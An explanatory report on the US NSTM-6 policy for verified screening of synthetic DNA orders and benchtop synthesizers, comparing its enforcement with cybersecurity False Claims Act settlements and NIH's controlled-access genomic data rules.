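With NIST in charge of the list and the algorithm, suppliers will at least have one official answer to the question Ram raised. Its accuracy will be limited by the underlying science, because predicting what an unfamiliar protein does is difficult. If all suppliers use the same algorithm, a sequence that escapes one screener may escape them all. A common standard is still probably safer than letting each supplier set its own, because someone seeking dangerous DNA needs only one careless company, and NIST can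 correct a shared error for everyone at once.

Drew Endy of Stanford University told *Science* that the move from voluntary screening to verified screening was real progress. He also doubted that NIST would have the money to carry it out, given how much the agency has to do in a short time. The White House made NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding", so the policy does not guarantee that money.

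His doubt is the most serious objection to NSTM-6, because the purchasing rule cannot work until NIST has finished its work. Suppliers cannot qualify without a verified screener, and NIST cannot verify a screener until it has standards to test it against. If NIST runs late, funding agencies will surely postpone the rule rather than leave their grantees with nobody to buy from. NIST already has benchmarks, or sets of test problems, for screening tools, which Hopkins described as "maturing" in August. But it will also need staff to run the tests, review the results and repeat the process as the software changes.

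### Eleven months to full force

The government will phase in the requirements over 340 days, with the last taking effect on 11 October 2027 if the count starts on the day of issue. NTI also says the policy will reach full force in October 2027. The policy's design largely dictates the order of work, since a useful list of suppliers depends on NIST's standards and verification, and the list must exist before a grantee can be at fault for ignoring it.

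A supplier that missed the October 2026 deadline for 50-nucleotide screening may have gained almost a year to comply. The health department's voluntary 2023 guidance remains in place. CITI Program says NSTM-6 will supersede the relevant parts of that guidance only when fully implemented.

The Energy Department's award term names the 2024 framework, so until the department amends its existing awards, recipients probably still have to find a supplier that attests to following it. But a company due to renew its attestation by 1 January 2027 could reasonably wonder why it should promise to follow a framework that no longer exists. A short notice from each funding agency would clear this up.

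Before the purchasing deadlines, universities can find out which of their laboratories buy synthetic DNA, which companies they use and who owns a benchtop synthesizer. CITI Program advises organisations to start assessing the effect on their research before then. Universities also need to warn their partner institutions, because the condition covers subrecipients.

### Machines that need permission

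NSTM-6 applies to benchtop synthesizers as well as mail-order DNA. Grantees must buy the machines from Adherent Suppliers, and the machines must run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised. A scientist making a gene at her own bench will have to submit its sequence for the same kind of check that a DNA company would arrange. The policy will allow limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified, which should help laboratories that keep confidential work off the internet.

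The 2024 framework would have required machines to screen sequences from October 2026, but manufacturers would have vouched for their own products. Under the new policy, NIST has to verify the screener that gives permission, which is a considerable improvement for new machines.

Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University objects that the policy applies only to newly made synthesizers, although many machines already in use could be misused. The government encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy older machines back, but does not require them to. Few owners will want to exchange a synthesizer that makes any sequence for one that needs outside approval, unless the manufacturer offers a generous discount.

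Gronvall's objection applies to purchasing conditions in general, because they take effect only when a laboratory buys something, and a laboratory that bought a good machine in 2023 may not need another for years. The 2024 framework partly addressed this by limiting who could buy the machines' chemicals. Those limits could stop an unsuitable owner from running an old machine, but they could not make the machine check the sequences a legitimate owner entered.

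### The 900-nucleotide order in November 2027

The laboratory manager who ordered a 900-nucleotide gene in April 2025 only had to find a supplier's attestation. Suppose she places the same order in November 2027, after NIST and the other agencies have finished their work on time.

She now checks that the supplier is on the federal list, or her university's ordering system checks automatically. The company verifies her identity and sends the sequence to its screener. If NIST keeps the 50-nucleotide comparison planned for the old framework, the screener's software could examine 851 overlapping stretches of the gene, compared with 701 at the 200-nucleotide length used in 2025.

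If the gene comes from a harmless soil bacterium, the screener will most likely clear it and the company will ship it. If it encodes a surface protein of a listed virus, the screener flags the order and reports it to the authorities. The company then asks the manager about the work and checks her answers. If the explanation is good, the vaccine project should get its gene, perhaps a few days late. If the company still has doubts, it reports those too. It keeps records of the order until at least November 2035.

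The manager does very little in either year. The important difference is that NIST will have tested the screener before her order reaches it.

| | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of screening | Supplier's own attestation | Screener verified by NIST |
| Where buyers look | Supplier's website, or a copy of its attestation | Public list of Adherent Suppliers |
| Length threshold | 200 nucleotides, falling to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
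| Sequences of concern | Federal control lists, with other harmful sequences added from October 2026 | List and algorithm maintained by NIST |
| Suspicious orders | Supplier reports orders it declines | Screener reports flagged orders; supplier reports unresolved concerns |
| Records | At least three years | At least eight years |
| Benchtop synthesizers | Manufacturer vets buyers; machine screens sequences from October 2026 | New machines refuse jobs without a verified screener's approval |
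| Named penalties | None | Immediate loss of funding and up to five years of ineligibility |

A lab manager might charge a synthetic gene to a private foundation's grant. In 2025 it was unclear whether the federal condition would apply to such an order. NTI and CITI Program both say the new duty falls on recipients and subrecipients of federal life-science money, and a recipient is normally the whole university. On that reading, the order must still go to an Adherent Supplier. However, NTI also says the policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, without discussing those inside universities that have federal grants. A cautious university will use Adherent Suppliers for every order, which is also easier than asking purchasing staff to trace the money behind each one.

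### A small purchase and a large penalty

NSTM-6 sets the heavier penalties that President Trump's May 2025 order called for. A violation can bring immediate loss of funding and up to five years of ineligibility for federal money. The policy also ties compliance to the government's payment decisions under the False Claims Act. NTI points out that a single researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

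These penalties are far out of proportion to the price of most DNA orders. Under NSTM-6, a university could lose its grant over a $300 purchase from an unlisted supplier. It could also owe triple damages under the False Claims Act. The government could argue that it would not have paid the grant at all had it known about the violation, and if a court accepted that argument for a $400,000 payment, the damages would come to $1.2 million. The government would still have to show that the university acted knowingly, and a court might well put the loss much lower.

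Officials will seldom want to cut off a large university's funding over one careless purchase, so the maximum penalty may never be used. Its main effect will probably be on administrators. A university that could lose its funding through one scientist's mistake has good reason to block unlisted suppliers centrally. Blocking them takes little effort once the list exists, and it works even if no federal official ever examines an order.

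Collective responsibility may also make people less willing to admit mistakes. A graduate student who discovers that her laboratory bought from an unlisted company could harm the whole university by reporting it. Agencies could reduce this problem by saying in advance that they will treat prompt disclosure leniently and reserve the five-year bar for deliberate or repeated violations.

### The July policy on high-risk research

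A sequence check cannot reveal everything a scientist plans to do with the DNA. The United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research, dated 20 July 2026 and announced by NIH on 28 July, addresses the experiments themselves. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Gain-of-function experiments give an organism new or stronger abilities, and the policy focuses on those that could make a biological agent more harmful to society.

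To meet the definition reported by Mondaq, the research must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of achieving one of several listed outcomes, and must also be capable of causing significant negative consequences for society. The outcomes include making an agent's effects more harmful, weakening immunity or vaccines, helping an agent resist treatment or avoid detection, and making it spread more easily. The ban covers work in the United States and abroad.

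The previous rules relied mainly on lists of pathogens. The July policy can apply to any biological agent if the experiment meets both parts of the definition, so institutions must assess all their proposed and continuing life-science research, including projects that nobody had thought dangerous. Work that might fall under the ban can still receive federal money after a stricter review, in which the institution and the government must weigh the risks and benefits and plan how to reduce the risks, and an independent body must examine the work. Collaborations with designated countries, institutions or individuals face separate prohibitions, and other foreign research gets a risk-based review.

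Institutions will need a new review structure, a responsible official and annual training for researchers. They will also have to monitor certain research that the federal government does not fund. The July policy, like the NIH Guidelines, can therefore apply to a charity-funded project at a federally funded university.

The July policy carries much the same penalties as NSTM-6. False certifications can expose institutions to liability under the False Claims Act, and violations can lead to loss of funding and up to five years of ineligibility. But the two policies require very different certifications. A university can check a DNA supplier against a list and be almost certain that it has complied. Whether an experiment carries a "substantial risk" of a dangerous outcome is a scientific judgement, and two competent committees may disagree. The government would find it harder to prove that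 a university had knowingly made a false statement about such a judgement than to show that it had bought DNA from an unlisted company.

Agencies had up to 120 days to write guidance on the July policy. That deadline, 17 November, fell twelve days after the release of NSTM-6, so universities have to prepare for both policies at once. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects the DNA policy alone to create an enormous amount of work for biosafety officers. Purchasing staff could take over much of the routine checking of suppliers once the federal list is ready, but someone will still have to deal with machines, unusual orders and suspected violations. Reviewing every life-science project under the July policy will probably take more time, and it requires people who understand the biology.

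### What the policy leaves open

Esvelt welcomed NSTM-6 because it makes synthetic DNA harder to misuse and because the government has at least begun to act. But he finds some of its key wording vague and worries about the 50-nucleotide threshold. He warns that a would-be bioterrorist could order many short pieces from different suppliers and join them together. Even verified screeners that can compare several clients' orders cannot check pieces that suppliers never send them, so lowering the threshold may eventually be necessary. That would make the system slower and more expensive, because scientists order very short pieces in huge numbers for routine tests.

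He also notes that the policy binds only researchers with federal funding. He hopes it will lead companies to screen all their customers, which would make it harder for a skilled person working alone to obtain dangerous DNA. The White House shares this hope and wrote in the policy that agencies should implement it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders". NTI calls this an aspiration because the policy has no way to enforce it.

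A supplier with many private buyers may keep separate screening rules for them and for its federal customers. Once it has arranged verified screening for federal customers, it can extend that screening to everyone without much new software, but Gammack writes that screening delays some orders and occasionally forces a company to turn away business.

Foreign suppliers face a similar choice. Gronvall notes that the policy applies only within the United States, but a company abroad that wants to sell to American grantees will have to meet the same requirements as a domestic one. Hopkins expects American market-access rules to spread screening internationally in this way, without a treaty. At least one German company attested to the 2024 framework, so the American market does have some influence abroad. That influence will vary, and a supplier that sells only in its own region can ignore NSTM-6.

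Gronvall's broader criticism is that synthetic DNA is only one route to a dangerous pathogen. Scientists can alter DNA in many ways without synthesizing it, and no supplier screens those experiments. The July policy covers some of them because it applies according to what an experiment could produce, regardless of where the DNA came from. But like NSTM-6, it depends on an institution's federal funding and on people following the rules, and it would not stop a determined person working in secret.

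She supports screening but wants more money for vaccines, hospital preparedness and other defences that would help in any pandemic, natural or deliberate. These would protect people even if a screener missed a dangerous order. Spending on them may compete with NSTM-6 for federal money, and the White House has not guaranteed NIST's share, but it does not compete directly for the time of DNA companies and purchasing offices.

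The government must review the policy at least every four years, and a future administration can revise it sooner. Until NIST publishes its standards, suppliers will not know exactly what they have to build.

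## How supplier rules for cybersecurity and equipment have been enforced

Nobody knows yet how federal agencies will use the penalties in NSTM-6, because its purchasing rule will not be fully in force until October 2027. The closest precedent is in cybersecurity. The Defense Department has long restricted which cloud services its contractors may use for sensitive information, and since 2021 the Justice Department has pursued companies and universities that broke this rule and others like it. Grant recipients have their own supplier rule, which bans them from spending award money on telecommunications equipment from certain Chinese companies.

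### Which cloud services a defence contractor may use

Military contractors handle a lot of sensitive but unclassified information, such as engineering drawings. A standard contract clause, *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), sets rules for protecting it. Contractors had until the end of 2017 to implement the 110 security requirements in NIST publication SP 800-171.

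A contractor that wants an outside cloud company to store, process or transmit this information must "require and ensure" that the company meets the "Moderate" baseline of FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, or an equivalent standard. The cloud company must also comply with the Pentagon's rules on reporting cyber incidents, preserving evidence and giving investigators access. Contractors must copy the clause into subcontracts that involve the same kind of information, much as the Energy Department's grantees had to pass on the condition about DNA.

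The cloud rule dates from 2016, and people argued for years over what "equivalent" meant, according to Federal News Network's *DoD's new memo puts stricter requirements on cloud providers*. Until the Pentagon issued a memorandum on the question, contractors had to choose a supplier that met the standard without an agreed way to tell which ones did. *No Longer Cloudy*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that a cloud company now needs either FedRAMP authorisation or an outside assessment confirming that it meets every Moderate control. Buyers of DNA had an easier task under the 2024 framework, since they could rely on a supplier's attestation.

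Contractors also score their own security. They start with 110 points and subtract points for each requirement they have not met, and the total can be negative. They post the score in a Pentagon database. They must also keep a security plan for each system and a plan, with dates, for meeting the remaining requirements. Investigators can compare these written claims with the contractor's computers.

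### The Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative

In October 2021 the Justice Department set out to treat broken cybersecurity promises as fraud. *Deputy Attorney General Lisa O. Monaco Announces New Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative* names both government contractors and grant recipients as targets. The department would use the False Claims Act, which allows multiplied damages and rewards whistleblowers, against anyone who knowingly supplied deficient cybersecurity products or services, misrepresented their security practices, or failed to monitor and report incidents as required. The department created no new security duties, but told contractors and their employees that the government would start enforcing the duties already in their contracts.

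There are still few cases. Arnold & Porter counted 17 settlements in the initiative's first five years. By comparison, whistleblowers filed 1,297 False Claims Act suits of all kinds in fiscal year 2025, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Health care accounted for more than $5.7 billion of that year's recoveries.

### ILC Dover

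In the largest settlement, the defence and aerospace company ILC Dover and its affiliate ILC Astrospace agreed on 3 November 2026 to pay $13 million over contracts and subcontracts for the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA. The government alleged that they had submitted false claims from January 2018 to October 2024. The White House issued NSTM-6 two days after the settlement.

From February 2023, ILC allegedly stored engineering, manufacturing and quality documents with an outside cloud provider without ensuring that the provider met the FedRAMP baseline. As an example, the whistleblower alleged that ILC used standard Office 365 for email when it should have used a more secure version called GCC High, according to Arnold & Porter. The settlement does not mention this example. If he was right, ILC broke a federal supplier rule by using the ordinary version of a very common product,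 and a researcher could easily make the same kind of mistake with an AI tool.

The other allegations were about missing controls and paperwork. Crowell & Moring's *Two New FCA Cybersecurity Settlements Highlight The Importance Of Mastering The Basics* (2026) lists multi-year periods when ILC allegedly had no proper security plans or no plans for fixing known faults. ILC Astrospace posted no security score for almost four years, and ILC Dover allegedly lacked an accurate one.

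ILC's own advisers may have provided the most damaging evidence. Consultants told the company in November 2018, and again in September 2024, that dozens of required controls were missing. According to the government, ILC's scores would have been -59 and 21 out of 110. The Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) notes that the government may use such assessments to show, as the False Claims Act requires, that a contractor knew about its failures.

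ILC's former security director (director of cybersecurity, according to Crowell & Moring) began the case. He said he had raised his concerns inside the company but ILC had not dealt with them. He also claimed that ILC had fired him for speaking up. ILC paid him a separate $180,000, which Arnold & Porter take to be the settlement of that claim.

ILC did not admit liability, and no court found that it had broken the law. MORSECORP, another defence contractor, did make admissions when it paid $4.6 million, according to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. ILC's $13 million settlement, half of it restitution, was purely financial. Steptoe's *The Cost Of Cyber Noncompliance* (2026) notes that the agreement required no repairs, outside monitor or progress reports.

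The government did not allege that anyone had stolen information from ILC. A university could likewise face a claim under NSTM-6 for buying harmless genes from an unlisted supplier, because the choice of supplier is itself the violation.

### Penn State and Georgia Tech

Two universities have settled similar cases. Pennsylvania State University agreed in October 2024 to pay $1.25 million in a case covering 15 contracts or subcontracts involving the Defense Department or NASA, according to the Justice Department's *The Pennsylvania State University Agrees to Pay $1.25M*. The government alleged that between 2018 and 2023 the university had not implemented required controls and had used a cloud provider that did not meet the Pentagon's standard.

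Penn State's scores disclosed that some controls were missing, but the government alleged that the university had misstated when it would fix them and had not followed its plans to do so. A university that tells a funder when it will have a compliant purchasing system should therefore be careful about the date it gives.

Matthew Decker, the former chief information officer of Penn State's Applied Research Laboratory, brought the case and received $250,000. According to the law firm Carlton Fields, he claimed that he tried to raise the problems with university leaders and that they suppressed his concerns.

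The Georgia Tech case was about a single laboratory, Astrolavos, which did cyber-defence research for the Air Force and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. The Justice Department's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000* describes three main allegations. The first two are that the laboratory ran no antivirus software until December 2021 and had no security plan until at least February 2020. The third is that Georgia Tech, which had no campus-wide computer system, reported a score of 98 in December 2020 that was supposedly for the whole campus but was based on an environment the government called "fictitious".

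Christopher Craig and Kyle Koza, two former members of the university's cybersecurity team, filed the suit and shared $201,250. The government's complaint quoted former employees on why the laboratory could ignore the rules. Arnold & Porter's *School's Back in Session* (2025) reports that they called researchers who won large contracts "star quarterbacks" and said leaders did not want to discourage them with burdensome requirements. If a rule on DNA purchases requires administrators to confront a famous professor about each order, they will show the same deference, which is another reason to let the ordering system block unlisted suppliers.

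Unlike the other defendants, Georgia Tech contested the case. It argued that its work was "fundamental research" and so exempt from the cybersecurity requirements, and that the government had not adequately alleged a false statement, knowledge or materiality. The Justice Department replied that "common sense alone" showed the requirements were material, since the Pentagon was paying the laboratory to help defend against cyberattacks. The parties settled before the judge ruled. The law firm Arnold & Porter had not seen any defendant under the initiative litigate beyond a motion to dismiss. The government has therefore collected a good deal of money without a court deciding whether its legal theory is correct.

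The university settlements were small relative to the contracts involved. Report on Research Compliance's *GA Tech ‘Worked Hard to Educate’ DOJ* (2025) says the claims against Georgia Tech concerned two contracts that had paid more than $30 million, so the $875,000 settlement was less than 3 per cent of their value. At that rate, a university that broke a rule under a $400,000 grant would pay under $12,000, compared with $1.2 million if a court tripled the whole grant. The gap suggests that universities should not assume the government will recover three times what it paid, though one settlement is a poor basis for prediction and the Justice Department did not explain the figure.

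Penn State's agreement did not mention restitution. Crowell & Moring (2024) suggested that, without a breach, the government may have found it hard to prove a loss. It would have the same difficulty if a university bought a harmless gene from an unlisted supplier. For most universities, losing federal funding for up to five years is probably the more serious threat in NSTM-6.

Neither university admitted wrongdoing, and the Justice Department did not require either to improve its security. Decker's suit, filed in October 2022, took two years to settle, and Georgia Tech's case took three. Enforcement like this can make other institutions more careful, but it is too slow to stop a dangerous order.

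### How violations come to light

Whistleblowers started 11 of the 17 cases that Arnold & Porter counted. Later in November 2026, Johnson Controls settled after two more whistleblowers sued. The company had supplied heating, ventilation and other building products under 25 federal contracts or subcontracts. National Law Review's *Another FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Signals Continued Commitment to Enforcement Priorities* describes a similar case at Honeywell Aerospace, where a former IT employee complained about the network the company used for its quantum-computing contracts.

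| Defendant | Settlement | Who reported the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Penn State (October 2024) | $1.25 million | Former chief information officer of a university laboratory |
| Georgia Tech (September 2025) | $875,000 | Two former members of the cybersecurity team |
| Honeywell Aerospace (September 2026) | Over $2 million | Former IT employee |
| ILC Dover (November 2026) | $13 million | Former security director |
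| Johnson Controls (November 2026) | $5 million | Two whistleblowers in separate suits |

Companies occasionally report themselves. Aero Turbine, a California defense contractor, and its private-equity owner paid $1.75 million after a voluntary disclosure and received credit from the government for cooperating, according to the Justice Department's *California Defense Contractor and Private Equity Firm Agree to Pay $1.75M*.

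These cases include only violations that somebody reported and the government chose to pursue. ILC's alleged failures lasted almost seven years, and many other contractors may have similar problems that no security director has reported. More cases are coming. Julie Bracker, the lawyer who brought both university cases, told Report on Research Compliance in 2025 that her firm had more than a dozen cybersecurity suits under seal and was investigating another dozen.

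The successful cases needed a written standard, a statement to the government about compliance, documents showing that the statement was wrong, and an insider willing to report it. NSTM-6 should provide the standard, and a university's acceptance of the award term can serve as its statement. The documents should be better evidence than those in most cybersecurity cases, because an invoice names the supplier and an investigator only has to check whether that company was on the federal list on the day of the order. The health department should therefore keep dated copies of the list.

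It is less certain that an insider would report a breach of the synthesis rules. Most of the people in the table worked in computing or security, so they knew the rules and could see that their employers were breaking them. A graduate student who orders a gene may never have heard of NSTM-6. Purchasing staff are more likely to notice a breach, but they have less reason to sue. A successful whistleblower usually gets between 15 and 30 per cent of the recovery, which may be a small sum, and speaking up can put their job at risk. The Honeywell employee alleged that the company had forced her out for raising concerns.

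Because enforcement depends on insiders, the constitutional challenge to whistleblower suits is also a serious risk. According to National Law Review's *Back to Status Quo*, the Supreme Court may be less likely to hear the question now that the Eleventh Circuit's ruling has left no split among the appeals courts. If whistleblowers lost the right to sue, they could still send tips to the government, but they would have less reason to risk coming forward.

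The Pentagon had planned to rely less on contractors' own scores by requiring outside certification. In July 2026, four months before the next phase of that programme was due to start, it suspended the phase and announced a review. Self-assessment remains in place. The White House is asking NIST to introduce outside verification for DNA screening, and the Pentagon's suspension is a reason to doubt that this will happen on schedule. Outside assessors can also come under suspicion. The ILC whistleblower made allegations against an accredited assessor that had worked for the company, although he later dropped them.

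### The ban on equipment from named companies

The closest existing supplier ban for grantees is section 200.216 of Title 2 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It implements Section 889 of a 2018 defence law and has applied to grant recipients since 13 August 2020, according to the Election Assistance Commission. eCFR's *Prohibition on certain telecommunications and video surveillance equipment or services* bars recipients and subrecipients from using grant or loan money to buy telecommunications equipment made by Huawei or ZTE. The ban also covers video surveillance and telecommunications equipment from Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua for public safety and other security purposes. NIH includes the prohibition in its grant terms.

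The rule is easy to understand because it names the forbidden companies, but buyers sometimes have to check more than the brand name. The ban also covers those companies' subsidiaries and affiliates, and systems in which their equipment is a substantial or essential component. A university could break the rule by buying a security system from an American installer without asking who made the cameras.

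NSTM-6 uses a list of approved suppliers, whereas the equipment ban names forbidden ones. A university may therefore buy equipment from an unknown company that has no link to a forbidden one, but it must avoid an unknown DNA supplier until the government approves it. The DNA policy is safer because a careless company cannot escape the rule by changing its name, but it may keep small or new suppliers out of the market while they wait for approval.

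The equipment ban also has a large gap, because it restricts only what recipients buy with award money. The law firm Taft notes that, unlike the rule for federal contractors, it does not stop recipients from using the equipment. A university can keep an old Huawei router, or buy a new one with its own funds. NSTM-6 has the same gap for benchtop synthesizers that laboratories already own. However, Congress told agencies to prioritise funding and technical support for institutions that need to replace banned equipment, whereas NSTM-6 only encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins.

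By accepting a grant, recipients certify that they will comply, so they do not have to sign a separate form. They make further certifications when they request payments and submit financial reports. A funder can therefore get a legally useful statement about suppliers from every grantee with almost no paperwork.

There is little sign that anyone has been penalized for breaking the ban. ProcurementExpress' *2 CFR 200 § 200.216*, a commercial index of audit findings, lists only six findings that cite the section, including one at a bus company, the Greater Roanoke Transit Company. An audit finding records a problem but is not a penalty. There also seem to be no public False Claims Act settlements over the grantee ban. The lack of cases may mean that nearly everyone complies, since other manufacturers also sell routers and cameras, or that hardly anyone checks.

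The audits suggest a way to find violations without waiting for a whistleblower. An auditor who already reviews a university's federal spending could sample its DNA invoices and compare the suppliers with the government's list. This would require little scientific knowledge and might catch careless purchases before they became a habit.

### Contracts are not grants

Most of the cybersecurity cases concern contracts, in which the government buys something for its own use and says how it wants the work done, while a grant usually supports the recipient's own project. In the Georgia Tech case, the Justice Department could argue that security was central to the contract because the Pentagon was paying for research on cyberattacks. It would be harder to argue that the choice of DNA supplier is central to a grant for studying yeast. The materiality language that President Trump ordered for the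 new screening policy should help the government, but no court has yet tested it in a case about buying DNA.

The False Claims Act applies to research grants. In May 2024 the Cleveland Clinic paid $7.6 million after the government alleged that it had not disclosed an investigator's support from a Chinese institution when he applied for NIH awards. Georgia Tech paid $90,000 in a different case, in which the Justice Department said the university's oversight was too weak to detect false claims to the National Science Foundation. Neither case was about a supplier. The Cleveland Clinic also had to follow a one-year corrective plan from NIH and set up mandatory training, more than the Justice Department asked of Penn State or Georgia Tech. A funder that wants to change how a university buys DNA may achieve more with conditions like these than with a lawsuit.

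The cases are less relevant to a DNA supplier that lies about its screening. Illumina, which makes machines for reading DNA, paid $9.8 million in July 2025 over allegations that it had sold federal agencies sequencing systems with cybersecurity vulnerabilities, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). But Illumina sold those systems directly to the government, whereas a university itself pays the company that supplies its genes.

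## Controlled-access genomic data: verifying researchers through their institutions

The NIST security standard in the defence cases also applies to biologists who use certain government data. NIH supports repositories of genetic and health data from research participants. The data don't include names, but a genome can still identify someone, so NIH opens the more sensitive collections only to researchers it has approved, which is called controlled access. Much of the genomic data can be obtained through dbGaP, the database of Genotypes and Phenotypes, which the National Library of Medicine runs.

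### From login to yearly renewal

Under NIH's *Controlled-Access Data Repository Guidebook* (2025), a university cancer geneticist who wants to study tumour data that another team deposited must be a permanent employee at the level of a professor or senior researcher to apply for access. Graduate students, postdocs and technicians cannot apply, but they may work with the data under her supervision.

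The researcher must first prove her identity. NIH wants every repository to use its Researcher Auth Service, a shared login that requires two proofs, such as a password and a code, and checks the person's identity against documents. Repositories that have not yet connected to it may use weaker checks. They can confirm that the applicant and her university's official have email addresses from the same institution, and they may search for her published papers. They must reject applications from personal addresses such as Gmail.

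In her request, she names the datasets she wants and describes her objectives, study design and analysis plan. She must also explain how the work fits any limits on the data's use, for instance if participants agreed only to cancer research.

The request then goes to the signing official, an administrator with the legal authority to commit the university. This official confirms that the geneticist works there and meets the criteria, and signs for the university. Nobody may fill two roles on the same request, so the geneticist cannot approve her own. A Data Access Committee of federal employees then decides whether to grant access.

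She and the signing official sign a data use agreement. They promise not to identify participants or pass data to anyone the request does not cover. They must report a breach within 24 hours and send a detailed account within three business days. NIH may post her name, university and project online.

Approval lasts at most 12 months. To renew it, the researcher reports her progress, publications and any violations, and the signing official signs again. If she has finished, she must destroy every copy of the data except any the law requires her to keep.

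### The security standard

Researchers can download the data, so NIH also needs the computers that receive them to be secure. Since 25 January 2025, new and renewed agreements for controlled human genomic data have required users to follow an updated security standard. Users must attest that their institution complies with NIST SP 800-171, which defence contractors also have to follow. Users outside the United States who cannot meet it may use the international standards ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002 instead. NIH (2025) told universities that it would accept either of the two latest revisions of the NIST publication. Researchers who keep or analyse the data on an outside cloud service must attest to that company's compliance too, according to the University of Maryland, Baltimore.

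The *NIH GDS Security Standards Update* from Washington University in St. Louis gives a later starting date, 2 April 2025, and says existing users could follow the old rules until their projects closed or came up for renewal. With either starting date, annual renewal should have brought everyone under the new standard by about spring 2026. A condition written only into new grants would take longer to reach everyone.

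The attestation is less demanding than it sounds. The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, a large US project on children's brain development, publishes the wording that researchers must accept. Its *NIST Attestation Language* (2026) counts an institution as compliant if it has a plan with milestones for reducing its security risks. This is sensible, because few universities could fix every fault at once. But a university with many faults can give the same answer as one with none, whereas defence contractors have to post a score.

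NIH has since extended its rules beyond genomics. In September 2025, it set common standards for all its controlled-access repositories, including access procedures and security requirements for users (NIH, 2025). Cheryl Jacobs (2026), in *NIH Controlled-Access Data Repository Security and Operational Standards*, explains that her NIH office had identified more than 40 NIH-supported repositories for which an NIH body reviewed access requests. An internal group had found in 2021 that these repositories had no common policy and no standard way of managing risk.

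The original deadlines were November 2025 and February 2026. Jacobs's later timetable set 27 January 2026 for the access procedures, 1 April for the security standards, and autumn for the rules on publishing who uses the data. The repositories must get an independent review of their security, which is more than NIH asks of the universities that download data from them.

### Countries of concern and AI models

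On 4 April 2025, NIH barred institutions in China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from its controlled-access repositories. The ban depends on where the institution is, and NIH's notice does not mention researchers' nationality. The ban is easy to apply because every applicant already has to name an institution.

NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025), a notice from the previous week, deals with two ways AI could expose the data. In the first, a researcher pastes controlled data into a public chatbot. NIH treats this as sharing the data with an outsider, which the agreement forbids.

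NIH's second concern is that a model trained on the data might reveal some of it to other people, so it counts the model, including its parameters, as a derivative of the data. Approved users may build such models if NIH has approved that use, but they may share them only with collaborators who are also approved users. They must delete the models when the project closes, although they can renew the project to keep using them. A geneticist who trains a model on controlled data therefore cannot publish the model for anyone to download, even if no NIH grant paid for the work.

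These restrictions are meant to last until NIH issues fuller guidance. NIH asked for suggestions between May and July 2025 in its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025). The restrictions are meant to protect the people whose genomes are in the data. The notice would not cover a model that could help someone design a dangerous virus if its developers had trained it on public data.

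### Requests, delays and costs

NIH (2026) estimated in a February filing that 1,123 investigators a year submit 4,430 requests through dbGaP, or about four each. It estimated that a first request takes the investigator 45 minutes and the signing official 30, and that a renewal takes them 15 and 18 minutes. Four new requests would take five hours of staff time. The system costs the federal government about $7.5 million a year, which includes registering studies and receiving data as well as handling requests.

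NIH based these times on simulations, and it did not report how long applicants wait for a committee's decision. That wait matters more to a scientist than the time spent on the form. The filing also shows that the estimated paperwork for researchers and officials fell from 158,776 hours a year to 9,783. NIH attributes this to fewer applicants and fewer requests from each, but it does not explain why demand fell or whether the new security standard contributed.

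Researchers seem to mind the forms less than the security standard. NIH received no comments on the forms when it invited them in July 2025, but the security standard has drawn many. Michelman (2026), in *New NIH security rules for genomic data sets are slowing research*, reports for *Science* that the standard is also prompting workarounds. Andrew Lynn, a neuroscientist at the University of Louisville, came across the requirement in spring 2025 when he went to download ABCD data for a new project.

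COGR, an association of research universities, had warned about the cost before the rule took effect. Its *Summary on Updates to NIH GDS Policy* (2024) describes the standard as much stricter than NIH's earlier guidance. NIH refused to postpone the January date but allowed some departures from individual controls, according to COGR's *Summary of Recent Updates to the NIH Genomic Data Sharing Policy* (2025).

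Much of the expense falls on individual departments. WashU's *NIST SP 800-171 Compliance for Controlled-Access Data Security* requires the centre or department to pay for building and maintaining a compliant system, hire an outside firm to find the gaps, review its compliance every year and bring in an outside reviewer every three years. The university's own environments on Box, Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud did not meet the standard, so researchers could not keep the data there. In its filing, NIH says that applicants bear no cost beyond their time. That is true of the forms, but it is misleading because it leaves out what a laboratory has to spend before it can truthfully complete them.

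### Known violations

NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* (2018) lists 38 cases between 2007 and July 2018. Some were mistakes by the institutions that supplied the data. In one, a dataset included a participant who had withdrawn from the study. Because NIH knew who had downloaded the dataset, it could confirm that all 49 users had destroyed their copies.

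The New York Times' *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for ‘Race Science’* (2026) later counted at least 63 occasions since 2007 on which data from NIH's genomic repositories were improperly released, used for unapproved purposes or left vulnerable to theft. In dozens of cases, NIH suspended researchers' access and demanded that they destroy the data. Three or four known incidents a year is few for a system that handles thousands of requests. But the newspaper found that NIH relies heavily on researchers' promises to comply, so nobody knows how many violations have gone unnoticed.

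The case in the newspaper's headline involved a small group of researchers who used data from the ABCD Study and another project to promote claims about race. According to the ABCD Study's *What happened that led to the New York Times article of 1/24/2026?*, they gave NIH misleading information in their request and broke the terms of use. Derrington notes in *Open Science, Counterscience, and the Limits of Trust* that they analysed data on home computers. More careful identity checks would not have helped, because the problem was what they planned to do. A university signing official would also have had difficulty spotting the misuse, because the official could not see work done on home computers.

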